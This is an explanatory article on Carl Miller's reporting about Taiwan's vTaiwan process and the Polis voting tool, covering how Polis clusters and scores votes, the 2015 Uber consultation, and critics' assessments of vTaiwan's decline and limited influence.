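# Carl Miller on digital democracy, vTaiwan and online deliberation

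## How vTaiwan and Polis work, and where they came from (2012 to 2016)

Carl Miller is a British researcher and journalist who writes about how digital technology affects political power. He founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media at Demos, a London think tank, in 2011, according to *Carl Miller*, his profile at ISD, a research institute where he is a senior fellow. His book *The Death of the Gods* (2018) describes how a new, digital kind of power weakens newspapers, experts, politicians and company bosses. In *Digital Democracy*, a page on his website, he says his reporting helped bring vTaiwan, a Taiwanese experiment in making rules, to Western attention. He now helps run related processes in England.

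Volunteers launched vTaiwan in 2015 to help Taiwan's government write rules, mostly about digital matters. People first give their opinions online. Citizens, officials and companies then meet to look for rough consensus, a result that nearly all sides can accept, rather than a majority vote or full agreement. Much of the online part runs on Polis (also written Pol.is), a tool in which people write short statements and vote on one another's.

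### g0v, the Sunflower movement and a minister's request

In 2012 the Taiwanese government released an online advertisement for its Economic Power-Up Plan, a stimulus package, with the message that the plan was too complicated to explain. So many viewers reported the video as fraudulent that YouTube took it down, as Miller recounts in an essay for the online magazine UnHerd. Four programmers responded with an interactive chart of the national budget, to show that the public could understand it. They registered the domain g0v.tw and began remaking other official websites. Taiwanese government addresses end in gov.tw, so a reader who replaced the letter o with a zero reached the volunteers' version. The resulting community, g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), has no leader. Its members are civic hackers, volunteers who use software and open-source methods to change how government works.

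Audrey Tang, a programmer, joined g0v in 2013, about three months after it started, according to Tang's interview with Miller for the BBC (transcript on archive.tw). But Miller writes in his essay that Tang was there from the beginning. Tang's first g0v project was a dictionary that merged the government's separate dictionaries of Taiwan's national languages.

The Sunflower movement began two years later. The government had promised a line-by-line public review of a services trade agreement with China. In March 2014 the ruling party, the Kuomintang, forced the agreement to a final vote before the review had begun. Protesters, many of them students, climbed a fence, broke a window and occupied the floor of parliament. They stayed for 22 days, according to Holopolis' *Reinventing Democracy through Civic Deliberation*, a text by vTaiwan contributors. g0v volunteers supplied internet connections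 and livestreams. Tang had been outside the night before the break-in and left a phone behind to keep the crowd online. On 6 April the speaker of parliament accepted the demand for a review procedure, and the occupation ended soon afterwards, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, by Tang and co-authors.

Tang told Miller that the protesters objected more to the procedure than to democracy. The government treated the agreement as a regulation rather than a law, so the public had only a week or two to comment on it.

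Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister who had come from IBM, took this up. Tang's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* dates her visit to a g0v hackathon to December 2014. There she asked for a platform on which the whole society could discuss policy rationally. She also asked how the government should regulate teleworking, when teleworkers had no union and their employers no association, and why Taiwanese founders registered their companies in the Cayman Islands. Ministries usually consult by calling in representatives, but in both cases there were none.

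The cabinet also hired Tang as a "reverse mentor", a young adviser to its ministers. Within vTaiwan, Tang began with the technical work, learned to facilitate from others, and by August 2015 was presenting vote results to a room of officials. In 2016 Tang joined the cabinet as minister without portfolio, responsible for open government, social innovation and youth participation. Jaclyn Tsai left the cabinet and became a g0v contributor, and Tang told Miller that the two had "swapped positions".

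### The stages of a consultation

A topic usually starts at the volunteers' Wednesday evening meeting, over dinner. It goes no further unless a government body and a vTaiwan facilitator both agree to take it on, according to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021). Officials can therefore veto a topic at the outset. Tang advised ministries to use the process early, while they still have no idea what to do, and to go elsewhere if they have already made their plans and want a quick poll.

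The process starts by establishing the facts. The organisers publish documents, slides and a glossary, and staff at the Science and Technology Law Institute, a body tied to the government, remove the jargon. People whom a rule would affect receive questionnaires and are asked who else should get one. Ministries answer questions on an online forum within seven days.

Next, vTaiwan uses Polis to collect opinions for about a month. Its facilitators move from facts to feelings, then to interpretations, and finally to decisions. The Polis vote is part of the feelings stage, which is why participants in the Uber consultation had to begin each statement with "I feel".

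Next the organisers invite the most active participants, experts and officials to an in-person meeting, which they livestream so that others can send in questions. The vote sets the meeting's agenda. In the last stage the organisers and officials turn any rough consensus into a guideline, a regulation or a bill. Tang said about a tenth of the topics reach parliament, since most need only a regulation. Participedia describes this last stage as forcing the government either to accept the result or to explain why not. But the government had no mandate to do either, and Plurality, which Tang co-wrote, lists this among vTaiwan's difficulties.

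### What Polis does with the votes

vTaiwan's first consultations ran on Discourse, ordinary forum software. That worked with a hundred or so participants, whose comments a facilitator could actually read. Uber promised to draw far more. One of g0v's founders, Kao Chia-liang, knew Colin Megill, whose Seattle start-up had been developing Polis since 2012. The developers rewrote parts of it while the Uber vote was running, because drivers wanted to take part on their phones. (They released the code as open source only in 2016, at the request of Taiwan's government, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023).)

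A participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can reply to one. In Polis' *Motivation*, the developers explain that they dropped threads so that newcomers could join at any time without having to work through earlier arguments. Tang gave Miller another reason for having no reply button, which is that trolls would exploit it.

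The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It also drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. The developers call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

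With a hundred statements, each participant is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, which can't be drawn. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce it to a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the direction along which participants differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. People who vote alike land near each other. People who have voted little would bunch up in the middle, since most of their cells hold averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number on which that person voted. This doubles the distance for someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements.

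The software then draws groups on the map by k-means clustering. This algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each person to the nearest, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries every $k$ from two to five and keeps the one that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. To prevent flicker, the display changes only after a new $k$ has come out best four times in a row. Since $k$ is never one, Polis always reports at least two groups, even where opinion is one smooth spectrum. It uses only the votes and never analyses the words.

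Once there are groups, Polis can score each statement for *group-informed consensus*. For a statement $c$, let $N_g$ be the number of people in group $g$ who voted on it, passes included, and $A_g$ the number who agreed. Then

$$\text{consensus}(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

Each fraction is roughly the share of a group that agrees, and the score is the product of those shares. Suppose group A has 298 voters, group B has 98, and everyone votes on two statements:

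| Statement | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 284 | 4 | 73% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Y | 194 | 64 | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

A simple majority count would put X first, but Polis puts Y first by a wide margin because any group that rejects a statement, however small, pulls the product towards zero. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing a share of exactly 0 or 1. They also give a statement with no votes a share of one half in each group, so it scores 0.25 here, well above X. Scores from different conversations are also hard to compare, because 80% support in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five.

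The choice of which statement to show next is a separate calculation, and people often confuse the two. Miller's essay describes Polis as giving visibility to statements with support from both sides. That fits the display of results, where a tab lists the majority opinions. It does not fit the voting queue in the version that Small and colleagues describe, where a statement's chance of coming up is proportional to

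$$\left[P_{\text{agree}}\,(1-P_{\text{pass}})\,(1+E)\,(1+2^{\,3-N/5})\right]^2$$

$P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated shares of all voters who agree and who pass, and $N$ is the number of votes so far. The last factor helps new statements get noticed, as it is 9 when a statement has no votes, 2 at fifteen votes and close to 1 after thirty. $E$ measures how far agreeing with the statement would move a person from the centre of the map, so it is large for statements that split the groups. Polis therefore shows divisive statements more often, because they help to place people on the map. *Semi Randomly*, part of The Computational Democracy Project's documentation for the software, confirms this. Statements that hardly anyone supports or that many people pass on are shown less often, but they can still appear if a moderator has let them in.

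$P_{\text{agree}}$ is calculated across all participants, regardless of group. If people pass on X and Y equally often, X will come up more often than Y, even though Y will be first on the consensus list.

So any pull towards bridging statements must come from what people see of the results. According to Tang, participants who can watch the map and the list of majority opinions start competing to write something the other side will accept. This is plausible, but it rests on the organisers' observation. Small and colleagues present it as their starting hypothesis, and in 2021 they knew of no study that had measured how the different displays affect voters.

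### The Uber consultation

Uber's cheaper service, uberX, let people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. vTaiwan asked whether uberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and car rental firms. The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants the aim was to find the range of groups and their common ground, not to count participants.

Miller's essay places the consultation after Tang had set up an office inside government, but it ran the year before. According to Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?*, which draws on the daily voting records, moderators entered the first statements on 30 June 2015 and the public voted from 15 July to 14 August. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. (Other counts of participants range from "close to 2000" to 3,000.) The organisers had invited taxi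 and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to widen the mix by region and gender. Moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and reworded some. The queue formula did not exist yet, so the developers had advised the moderators to keep the list short. After these removals and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained for the analysis.

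Polis found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third day on. According to slides on Speaker Deck, the final two groups made up 45% and 54% of participants. A statement calling on Taipei's city government to cancel Uber's company registration marked out the smaller group, and one about preferring an Uber when not in a hurry marked out the larger. The division was less clear-cut than these statements suggest. The axis separating the groups accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the map's other axis for 6.2%, so the map left out more than two thirds of the variation. Moats and Tseng found many people in the "anti-Uber" group who liked Uber's cheap service and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group who wanted compulsory insurance.

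The framing of a statement greatly affected whether people agreed with it. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, yet they accepted that taxi services could improve. Uber's supporters and opponents both wanted safety, liability insurance and fair rules. The most successful statement, which Miller reports had 95% agreement by the fourth week, was that the government should use Uber's arrival to make the taxi industry raise its standards, so that drivers and passengers would enjoy the same quality of service. The two hostile camps agreed on this, but it left open the question on the consultation page, whether uberX should have to follow the taxi laws.

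The meeting was on 27 August 2015, and a transcript is on archive.tw (2015). Tang presented six joint recommendations from the vote and admitted that some of them contradicted each other. The transport ministry, Uber and the company Taiwan Taxi then had about fifteen minutes each. The ministry's official argued that a true carpool driver is already going the passenger's way, whereas Uber set the prices and sent drivers out on request, which made it a taxi business. The official also said that the cities where Uber operated already had too many taxis. Uber called itself a matchmaker for idle cars and cited the Polis results as evidence that people wanted new rules. The chairman of a Taipei taxi association complained that he had driven to the meeting in a taxi and was refused entry to the government building. He also said he hoped to work with Uber.

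The sharpest exchange was over insurance. Uber promised cover of NT$20 million in its slides, and a critic repeatedly asked which company had issued the policy. Uber's representatives could not name it and eventually promised to show the policy to Jaclyn Tsai's office. Uber's lawyer accepted that drivers could get professional licences and police checks, but said that the rule requiring new vehicles was the harder obstacle. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* lists the commitments as they stood in 2016: Uber would encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and Taiwan Taxi would improve its service in return for being able to vary its fares with demand. Tang thought it very important to have such promises on a public transcript, because a company could not easily take them back.

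Nine months later, on 23 May 2016, the government pledged to ratify the points of consensus. The first, according to Tang, was that private cars dispatched through a digital platform would be legal. They would not have to be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up off the street. Shareable and Miller both add the condition that app-based services must not undercut existing taxi fares. Small and colleagues' summary of what the voters agreed on mentions neither car colour nor minimum fares, so officials seem to have done a good deal of interpretation in turning the vote into rules. The changes were to start in July. Shareable noted that Uber's drivers had meanwhile been getting more fines.

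## Miller's reporting and his argument about power (2018 to 2020)

Miller put some of his early questions to Tang in writing, and Tang's government office, the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), published the exchange as *Questions to Audrey Tang from Carl Miller (Demos)*. Miller asked whether ministers could chair large listening exercises instead of making decisions, whether Taiwan might write processes like vTaiwan into its constitution, and whether the world was about to reform democracy more generally. Tang was more cautious. Ten legislators had drafted a proposal on constitutional reform, but it had expired without a vote. A proposed Digital Communications Act would give vTaiwan's approach a legal basis, but only for digital matters. Tang thought that change around the world was still speeding up, but did not know whether it would later level off.

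Miller made bolder claims in his September 2018 UnHerd essay, "To save democracy, we must disrupt it", where he called vTaiwan the first digital democracy and a revolutionary moment. He also reported that, two months after the Uber pledge, Taiwan's premier wanted every substantial national issue to go through a similar process.

### Power in *The Death of the Gods*

Miller's book *The death of the gods* came out the same year. On the jacket, Miller asks whether digital technology has made individuals more powerful or more controlled, and his answer is both. In a review of the same title, the criminologist Blazej Kaucz summarises the shift in power as one from owning the means of production to owning the means of mediation, such as software and devices. Hackers gain power because they understand systems that other people only use. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple gain it too, and in the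 United States they use some of their money to finance politicians, so the new holders of power support the established ones.

Miller did not expect decentralised technology to solve this by itself. The sociologist David Beer, in *David Beer on the new class who have hacked the media*, quotes his warning that "just because a system is decentralised doesn't mean that power is decentralised". Miller's example was blockchain, a shared ledger with no central owner, which mostly benefits the few people skilled enough to exploit it. Beer's main complaint was that the book never settles what power is, so that influence, manipulation and scams all seem to count. But in a 2019 lecture reported in Coda Story's *Data and information is power*, Miller defined power as the ability to reach into another person's life and change it. By that definition, a consultation gives citizens power only if it changes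 something in people's lives.

Miller discusses Taiwan in the chapter on politics. According to a review on the blog Oikofuge, he argues there that social media works well for gathering protesters but very poorly for working out what they want, and he presents Tang's civic hacking as a remedy. In the 2019 lecture, Tang was his only encouraging example.

This can be read as claiming both that tools such as Polis give citizens some of the state's power and that they check the power of technology companies. Miller's Taiwan articles are nearly all about the state. They offer a little support for the claim about companies, since Uber made public promises, and Tang told Miller that the vTaiwan discussion of cyber-bullying ended with companies regulating themselves while civil society groups watched over them. But Uber was negotiating with a government that could fine its drivers, and vTaiwan did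 nothing to reduce the power of the large platforms. It even used Facebook to attract participants.

Miller later separated the two claims. In Carnegie Council's *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (2023), an interview about AI and power, he said that a consensus-seeking process would not resolve the problems created by very rich and powerful companies. He gave that job to states, which have courts, taxes and armies, and to new laws and professional codes, which he called "bars on the cage". He thought companies were the wrong bodies to weigh public safety against their own growth, however decent their staff. (In a January 2019 UnHerd essay on the public backlash against technology firms, he had written that most of the employees he knew were thoughtful people trying to do the right thing.) His case for vTaiwan therefore depends on how it affects the state's power.

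### What Miller saw in Taipei

In July 2019 Miller went to Taipei with a crew from *BBC Click*, the broadcaster's technology programme. The BBC published his written version, *Crossing Divides*, that October. In it he describes attending one vTaiwan meeting, on rules for e-vehicles, when the process had reached its final stage. The lighting was soft, everyone ate together, and the group discussed only issues on which Polis had already found wide agreement. Miller doesn't report what the meeting decided, so his eyewitness evidence is about the mood and the method.

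The crew also filmed a finance ministry meeting on vacant housing, where four people who had signed an online petition sat with officials from several cities. The meeting was part of a government process modelled on vTaiwan, and Tang took care to distinguish the two. The article's main example, the Uber consultation, had taken place four years earlier. Miller relied on what Tang and Colin Megill, the co-founder of Polis, told him about it.

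Tang's office published transcripts of the interviews, which show where some of Miller's argument came from. According to the archive.tw transcript for 19 July, an interviewer suggested that Polis "gamifies consensus", and Tang agreed. Miller asked whether vTaiwan was a way to make power flow out of government buildings. Tang replied that "there's power and there's power", explaining that the hierarchy inside ministries stays as it is while people outside gain the power to form networks. Asked whether the process might become another branch of government, Tang said, "I wouldn't say so", and called it an aid to whoever makes the decision.

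According to the SayIt transcript, the team asked Tang on 22 July whether the transfer of agenda-setting power was the core of vTaiwan. Tang said yes, it was about making sure that this power was "not concentrated in the public sector". Television interviewers often ask for short, clean answers, and Tang was free to disagree and sometimes did. Still, the most quotable statements of the theory are partly in Miller's own words, so they don't independently confirm it.

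The written article omits an exchange with Tang about a taxi driver the team had talked to. The driver had heard of Tang and online petitions but not vTaiwan, and he thought many Taiwanese people were not interested in politics. Tang compared asking him about vTaiwan to asking Britons whether they had heard of Nesta, an innovation charity.

### The argument and its support

Across the articles, Miller's argument has five steps:

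1. Elections give governments too little information about what citizens want.
2. Social media platforms compete for attention and therefore amplify division.
3. A platform with a different design can reward statements that win support across opposing groups.
4. Citizens can then set the agenda, as well as choose between answers.
5. Governments can act on the result, because most sides can live with it.

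Tang told Miller that elections convey little information, only "three bits every four years". A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of eight candidates conveys $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and a referendum conveys one. By the same arithmetic, a person who answers agree, disagree or pass on 27 statements, the average in the Uber consultation, conveys up to $27 \times \log_2 3 \approx 43$ bits. Tang is therefore right about information, but it is less clear that this shows anything about power, because a vote can remove a government, which a consultation can't do.

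Miller wrote in the online magazine Reasons to be Cheerful in 2020 that Twitter, Facebook and YouTube showed people whatever kept them looking at their screens, which was often outrage. He cited no measurements. In the interviews, Tang gave a different explanation, that where people can reply, those with the most time win the argument. The remedy for the first problem would be a new ranking, and for the second, removing the reply button. Polis changed ranking and replies at once, so the Taiwanese experience can't show which change mattered.

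Megill summed up the design as "Change the information structure and you can tweak power". The idea is that whoever decides what people see also influences which statements gather support, and so which demands reach officials looking for something popular to do. Nobody's formal authority has to change. If a platform promotes the angriest statements, the loudest faction is heard, whereas promoting statements that both camps accept gives people a reason to write ones the other camp can support.

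This theory is reasonable, but Miller got an important part of the mechanism wrong. He wrote for the BBC that Polis made divisive messages "invisible", and in 2020 that "you simply couldn't see these". Polis shows divisive statements but doesn't let people reply to them. The voting queue later came to favour such statements, and even in 2015 people must have seen them, because they voted on them. Polis draws its groups from those votes, so if it had hidden everything divisive, there would have been no opposing groups for a statement to bridge. Tang had told the BBC team on both days that Polis shows the divisions as well as the agreement.

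Miller's account of convergence has a similar problem. He told BBC readers that taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers formed four corners of the map, and that these became two groups as people wrote more nuanced statements. Polis groups people only by how they vote, so the names of the corners are somebody's interpretation. The number of groups had also fallen to two by the third day, too early for weeks of redrafting to explain it. Miller had called that split "the opposite of a consensus" in his UnHerd essay.

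Tang observed that within three or four weeks "we always find a shape where most people agree on most of the statements", with two or three divisive points against 20 or 30 shared ones. But one unresolved point can matter more than 30 agreed ones. The organisers also made agreement more likely by choosing narrow questions and turning some topics away. Tang explained that people will never converge if asked whether the sharing economy is good. When the justice minister proposed marriage equality, the volunteers declined it because they saw no reason an online process would find the people affected better than the usual methods.

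### Who sets the agenda, and who acts on it

Megill told Miller that in an ordinary vote "the cake is baked", and that the aim was to involve citizens while everyone was still arguing over the ingredients. Miller's best examples are in the 2020 article. Taiwanese people first argued over whether to cane drunk drivers and ended up discussing how to prevent drunk driving. A dispute over changing the island's time zone turned out to be about autonomy from China, which everyone wanted.

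Miller presents the drunk-driving and time-zone cases as vTaiwan cases. Yet Tang had told him the year before that drunk driving went through the participation officers, a network of civil servants in every ministry who run vTaiwan-style meetings. Citizens can propose topics, but the officers vote each month on which two cases to take. Tang also said that the drunk-driving law ended up with higher penalties as well as alcohol locks, a preventive measure. The time zone had come up in the same account, when Tang explained how ministries answer petitions.

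The same interview included a better example of citizens setting the agenda. A 15-year-old started an online petition against disposable plastics for a civics assignment, and about 5,000 people backed it. Officials had assumed the petitioner was a veteran activist. After a meeting with the ministry, a partial ban on plastic straws took effect in July 2019. Someone too young to vote had raised an issue with the government and got a result, which meets Miller's own definition of power. However, the topic came through the petition system, not from vTaiwan or a consensus score.

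The time-zone case also shows what is probably the weakest point in the argument. By Miller's account, everyone wanted autonomy and they "just disagreed on whether a time zone was the way to do it". Agreeing on the aim did not settle that question, and Tang listed the change among the requests that the government could not grant. The most popular statement in the Uber vote had also left the means unsettled. Limiting the final meeting to points of agreement, as in the e-vehicle case, makes it friendlier, but somebody else, usually officials, then has to decide the contested points. Agreement on aims can still help officials see which solutions nobody will fight.

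Governments do not always act on what participants agree. Miller wrote in 2018 that vTaiwan had broken a six-year deadlock over selling alcohol online, but in the interview a year later, Tang described this as the one case that had stalled. Participants had found a compromise in which alcohol would be delivered to convenience stores, where staff would check the buyer's identity. One parliament seemed to approve, but an election then brought in new members who did not take it up. Afterwards, vTaiwan began inviting legislators or their assistants at an early stage.

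The BBC team pressed Tang on what gave the process "teeth". Tang replied that it was "not about forcing anyone", because each party held part of the solution and committed on the public record to move a little. This works when a company or ministry cares about its reputation, but citizens have no remedy when it doesn't. Tang responded more convincingly to the objection that vTaiwan was "fine but rare", saying that the government had copied parts of it into ordinary rule-making. Draft regulations now went online for 60 days, up from a week or two, and ministries had to answer the main comments point by point. This extends the right to be heard much more widely than vTaiwan did, though ministries still write the drafts.

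### Miller's caveats and his forecast for 2020

Miller stated several limits himself. The most damaging is in the BBC article, where he wrote that nobody had yet tested vTaiwan on a real national division, "much less one that is already entrenched". He opens the article with Brexit, the American Congress and France's yellow-vest protests and suggests that Taiwan may have found the solution, but he had no evidence from conflicts of that kind. Members of g0v had raised this with the BBC team. Tang thought that on such issues ministries with links to churches, associations and other traditional organisations should help set the agenda, and that the result would no longer be vTaiwan.

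He also warned that online schemes can leave people out. In the UnHerd essay he wrote that the poorest and most vulnerable are the least likely to use technology for politics, and that busy citizens may not want the work of making policy. He looked at schemes in South Korea, Iceland, France and Finland as well as Taiwan, and concluded that some were "little more than check-box exercises".

By 2020 his examples included places outside Taiwan. About 2,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in a virtual town hall and agreed on better traffic flow, bike lanes, a more attractive waterfront and access to broadband. The London borough of Newham used it to inform parking policy, and Singapore's government used it to hear young people's views on active citizenship, inclusion and mental health. These examples show that other governments could run the software and that residents would use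 it, but Miller names no decision that followed in any of the three places. In *Taiwan Is Crowdsourcing an Everybody-Wins Democracy*, the version of the article reprinted that November by the Canadian news site The Tyee, Miller (2020) writes that the biggest hurdle is "yet to come": the process "has to be plugged into power".

Miller had hoped for more than this. His website lists WIRED pieces titled "Taiwan is making democracy work again. It's time we paid attention" and "We will see the Rise of Civic Hackers". He forecast that digital democrats would challenge representative government in 2020, and in the 2019 lecture he had predicted a new generation of politicians in Britain. Judging by his own article from 2020, the forecast for that year failed. Councils and governments were consulting people about parking and bike lanes, but elected representatives still made every decision. Miller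 now wrote that such a process must work within existing democracy, "which it both relies on and challenges". Tang had been telling him something similar since the written questions.

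## What became of vTaiwan, and what its critics say (2018 to 2026)

According to vTaiwan's website in 2018, 26 cases had gone through the process and 80% of them had ended in "decisive government action". Journalists and academics have since repeated the 80% figure, in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?* (Lee and Kuo, 2024) and *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms* (Li Vigni, 2026). Miller's totals differ from the website's and from one another.

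| Date | Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | vTaiwan's website, quoted by Lee and Kuo | 26, of which 80% | Topics discussed, and the share that led to government decisions |
| September 2018 | Miller, UnHerd | 16 of 19 | Topics with a result |
| July 2019 | Tang, interview with the BBC team | "maybe two dozen" | Laws and regulations |
| October 2019 | Miller, BBC | 11, with 8 waiting | Measures |
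| 2019 | Miller, WIRED | more than 20 | Regulations |
| 2020 | Miller, Reasons to be Cheerful | about a dozen | Measures |
| 2024 | Plurality | 28, of which 80% | Issues discussed, and the share that led to "legislative action" |
| 2026 | Official figures, quoted by Li Vigni | 28, of which 80% | Cases discussed, and the share with some government action |

Some of these numbers count topics and others count rules, and one topic can produce several rules or none. For example, Tang told the BBC team that vTaiwan had led to two changes in company law. Miller's 11 measures and eight waiting add up to 19, the number of topics he gave in his UnHerd essay, so he may have used the same list twice. If so, the list was old, because the website's count had already reached 26 by February 2018.

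Few of the results were laws. Tang estimates that about a tenth of topics reach parliament, which would be two or three of the 26. Yet *Plurality*, which Tang co-wrote, calls the results "legislative action", and Beth Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, describes the 26 topics as 26 pieces of national legislation.

"Government action" is also a low bar, as the online alcohol case shows. About 450 people took part in March 2016, and by late April the government had put their suggestions into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. A new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office that year, and her government withdrew every bill that was waiting for a vote. According to MIT Technology Review, the alcohol bill never came back. Drafting a bill is certainly government action, but this one changed nothing. (In 2022 the European Democracy Hub still listed online alcohol sales among the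 disputes that vTaiwan had solved.)

Even where a rule did change, the 80% doesn't show that vTaiwan changed it. A topic goes ahead only if a government body agrees to take it on, so the topics tend to be ones on which ministries already meant to act. Taiwan would surely have written some rule for Uber without a Polis vote. Measuring vTaiwan's effect would require comparing its topics with similar ones that ministries handled in the usual way, and none of these counts includes such a comparison. This problem is common. Li Vigni notes that Barcelona's city government says it approved more than 70% of the projects that citizens proposed on its platform, Decidim, but the figure includes projects that were already in the mayor's programme.

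vTaiwan's own volunteers have become more careful. One of them, Peter Cui, says in People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* that they have no numbers for how many policies they have directly shaped. They look instead at whether officials mention their discussions or invite them to further consultations.

### How vTaiwan lost its place in government

vTaiwan had discussed 26 topics by February 2018 and 28 by 2026. This fits what Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create it, told the Daily Beast: that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. Hsu said that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government does not have to adopt its recommendations. Noveck, who runs the Governance Lab, a research centre on public participation, wrote that this confirmed what she had "long suspected and feared". In 2018 she had called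 vTaiwan a step in the right direction and far more institutionalised than anything she had seen elsewhere.

vTaiwan was visibly in trouble by August 2018, when Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, told MIT Technology Review that it was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times come "close to death". Miller published his essay calling it a revolutionary moment the following month. The e-vehicle consultation he watched in 2019 had still not produced a regulation by early 2020, although Tang said the parties had reached agreement.

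According to Plurality, vTaiwan declined because the pandemic stopped its in-person meetings, the process placed heavy demands on volunteers, the government had no duty to respond, and the range of topics was narrow. The pandemic must have hurt a process built around a weekly dinner, but the trouble must have started earlier, because Yu made her remark more than a year before the pandemic began.

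vTaiwan's dependence on one minister explains more. When Noveck's team asked in early 2020 how vTaiwan would survive Tang's departure, Tang replied that it needed a minister who worked across departments and was willing to bring the right officials into the discussion. Jaclyn Tsai and then Tang had done this. The Digital Communications Act would have made this voluntary help a legal duty, but it failed to pass. Tang explained that the draft gave the job to the cabinet as a whole, while both main parties had since promised a dedicated digital ministry. Tang headed that ministry from its opening in August 2022 until leaving in 2024. According to Li Vigni, nobody took over the job of connecting vTaiwan to the government.

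By 2025 vTaiwan had no direct government support. People Powered describes a group of five to seven active volunteers who hold events for about 50 people, most well educated and aged between 20 and 40. In December 2024 the group discussed a new law against fraud because they thought parliament had neglected the law's effect on human rights. They also presented their work on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and Cui says some of it appears in the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law. In May 2026 Li Vigni called vTaiwan "now marginalised" and wrote that about half a dozen activists still met every week.

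### Join, the platform the government kept

The government meanwhile put its effort into Join, a website that it has run itself since 2015. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can post a proposal there. If 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned answer. The participation officers in the ministries help petitioners and steer the discussion. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* describes a group of businesswomen who wanted Taiwan to lift its restrictions on menstrual cups. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

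Join is much larger than vTaiwan. Plurality reports that about half the population has used it and that it has around 11,000 visitors a day. Join also covers subjects that vTaiwan never did, such as what time high schools should start. Tang said the participation officers had worked through 60 cases by early 2020.

However, only 289 of the 13,853 proposals posted by June 2022, or about 2%, had reached the threshold for an official reply. Officials can refuse a proposal in their reply, and the figures don't show how many of the 289 led to any change. Bertelsmann Stiftung praises the official replies as thorough but finds little real discussion on the site. Tang told MIT Technology Review that senior civil servants needed "some hand-holding" before they could see online commenters as people with expertise.

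The comparison between vTaiwan and Join is awkward for Miller's argument. He mainly emphasised Polis's design, which rewards statements that have support across opposing groups, but Join uses Polis only some of the time. Join differs from vTaiwan in having a signature threshold, a duty to reply and paid staff. These ordinary administrative tools kept citizens' proposals in front of officials after vTaiwan had faded, and vTaiwan's volunteers now rely on them too. They posted a petition on Join to get their ideas about the fraud law heard, and it passed the threshold, earning them a follow-up meeting planned for October 2025.

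### No power to bind, and few people taking part

Hsu called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth". Kao Chia-liang, the g0v founder who had brought in Polis, warned that if the government ignored the results, people would come to see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Tang replies that vTaiwan covers only the early stage, when officials are still defining the problem, and leaves the decision to elected representatives so as not to compete with them. This is a good reason not to make the results binding, but it doesn't address Kao's worry that the government would consult people and then ignore what they said.

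Spanish law forbids binding participation, so Barcelona explains in writing why it accepts or rejects each proposal on Decidim. For each accepted proposal, the city names the article of the plan or regulation that includes the idea. Of the four platforms Li Vigni compares, only Decidim comes close to sharing decisions with citizens. Li Vigni classes vTaiwan as a sophisticated form of consultation.

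Tseng (2022), in *Algorithmic empowerment*, compared Decide Madrid with vTaiwan after spending four months with the Madrid city council and three in Tang's office. Tseng judged that vTaiwan was better at showing people a range of views, while Madrid was better at acting on residents' views. Over four years Madrid spent €360 million on 132 proposals from residents. When residents voted for musical instruments in schools, which the council had no power to buy, officials bought them for public libraries and lent them to the schools. But Decide Madrid ranks proposals by total support, and free transfers on public transport and fines for dog mess stayed at the top of its list of three featured ideas for months. Proposals about refugees and other minorities had little chance.

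Madrid's system was vulnerable too, despite its money. It lost its funding when the city government changed in 2019, and only the budget vote had returned by 2021. Its channel for proposing new policies did far worse than the budget vote. Noveck reports that one of 28,000 proposals became policy.

Participation in vTaiwan was small by comparison. Each consultation drew between 350 and 2,300 people, according to Tseng. The 200,000 participants that supporters often cite can't be the number who voted, because even if all 28 topics had attracted 2,300 different people each, the total would be about 64,000. The figure probably comes from the size of vTaiwan's mailing list, which People Powered gives as 200,000 in 2020.

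Tang has never claimed that the participants represent the country. Tang told the BBC team that vTaiwan is not a referendum, and that mapping the range of feelings and possible solutions matters much more than "counting the headcounts". For this purpose, 450 people may be plenty, because only one person needs to think of a good way to check a buyer's age. The consensus score also gives a small group as much influence as a large one.

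But a group that never turns up has no influence, so a map made by people who are comfortable with online tools can show consensus on a rule that would hurt people who didn't take part. The defence also fails once anyone quotes the results as percentages, as Miller did with the 95% agreement in the Uber vote, because a percentage of self-selected volunteers is very weak evidence of what the public thinks.

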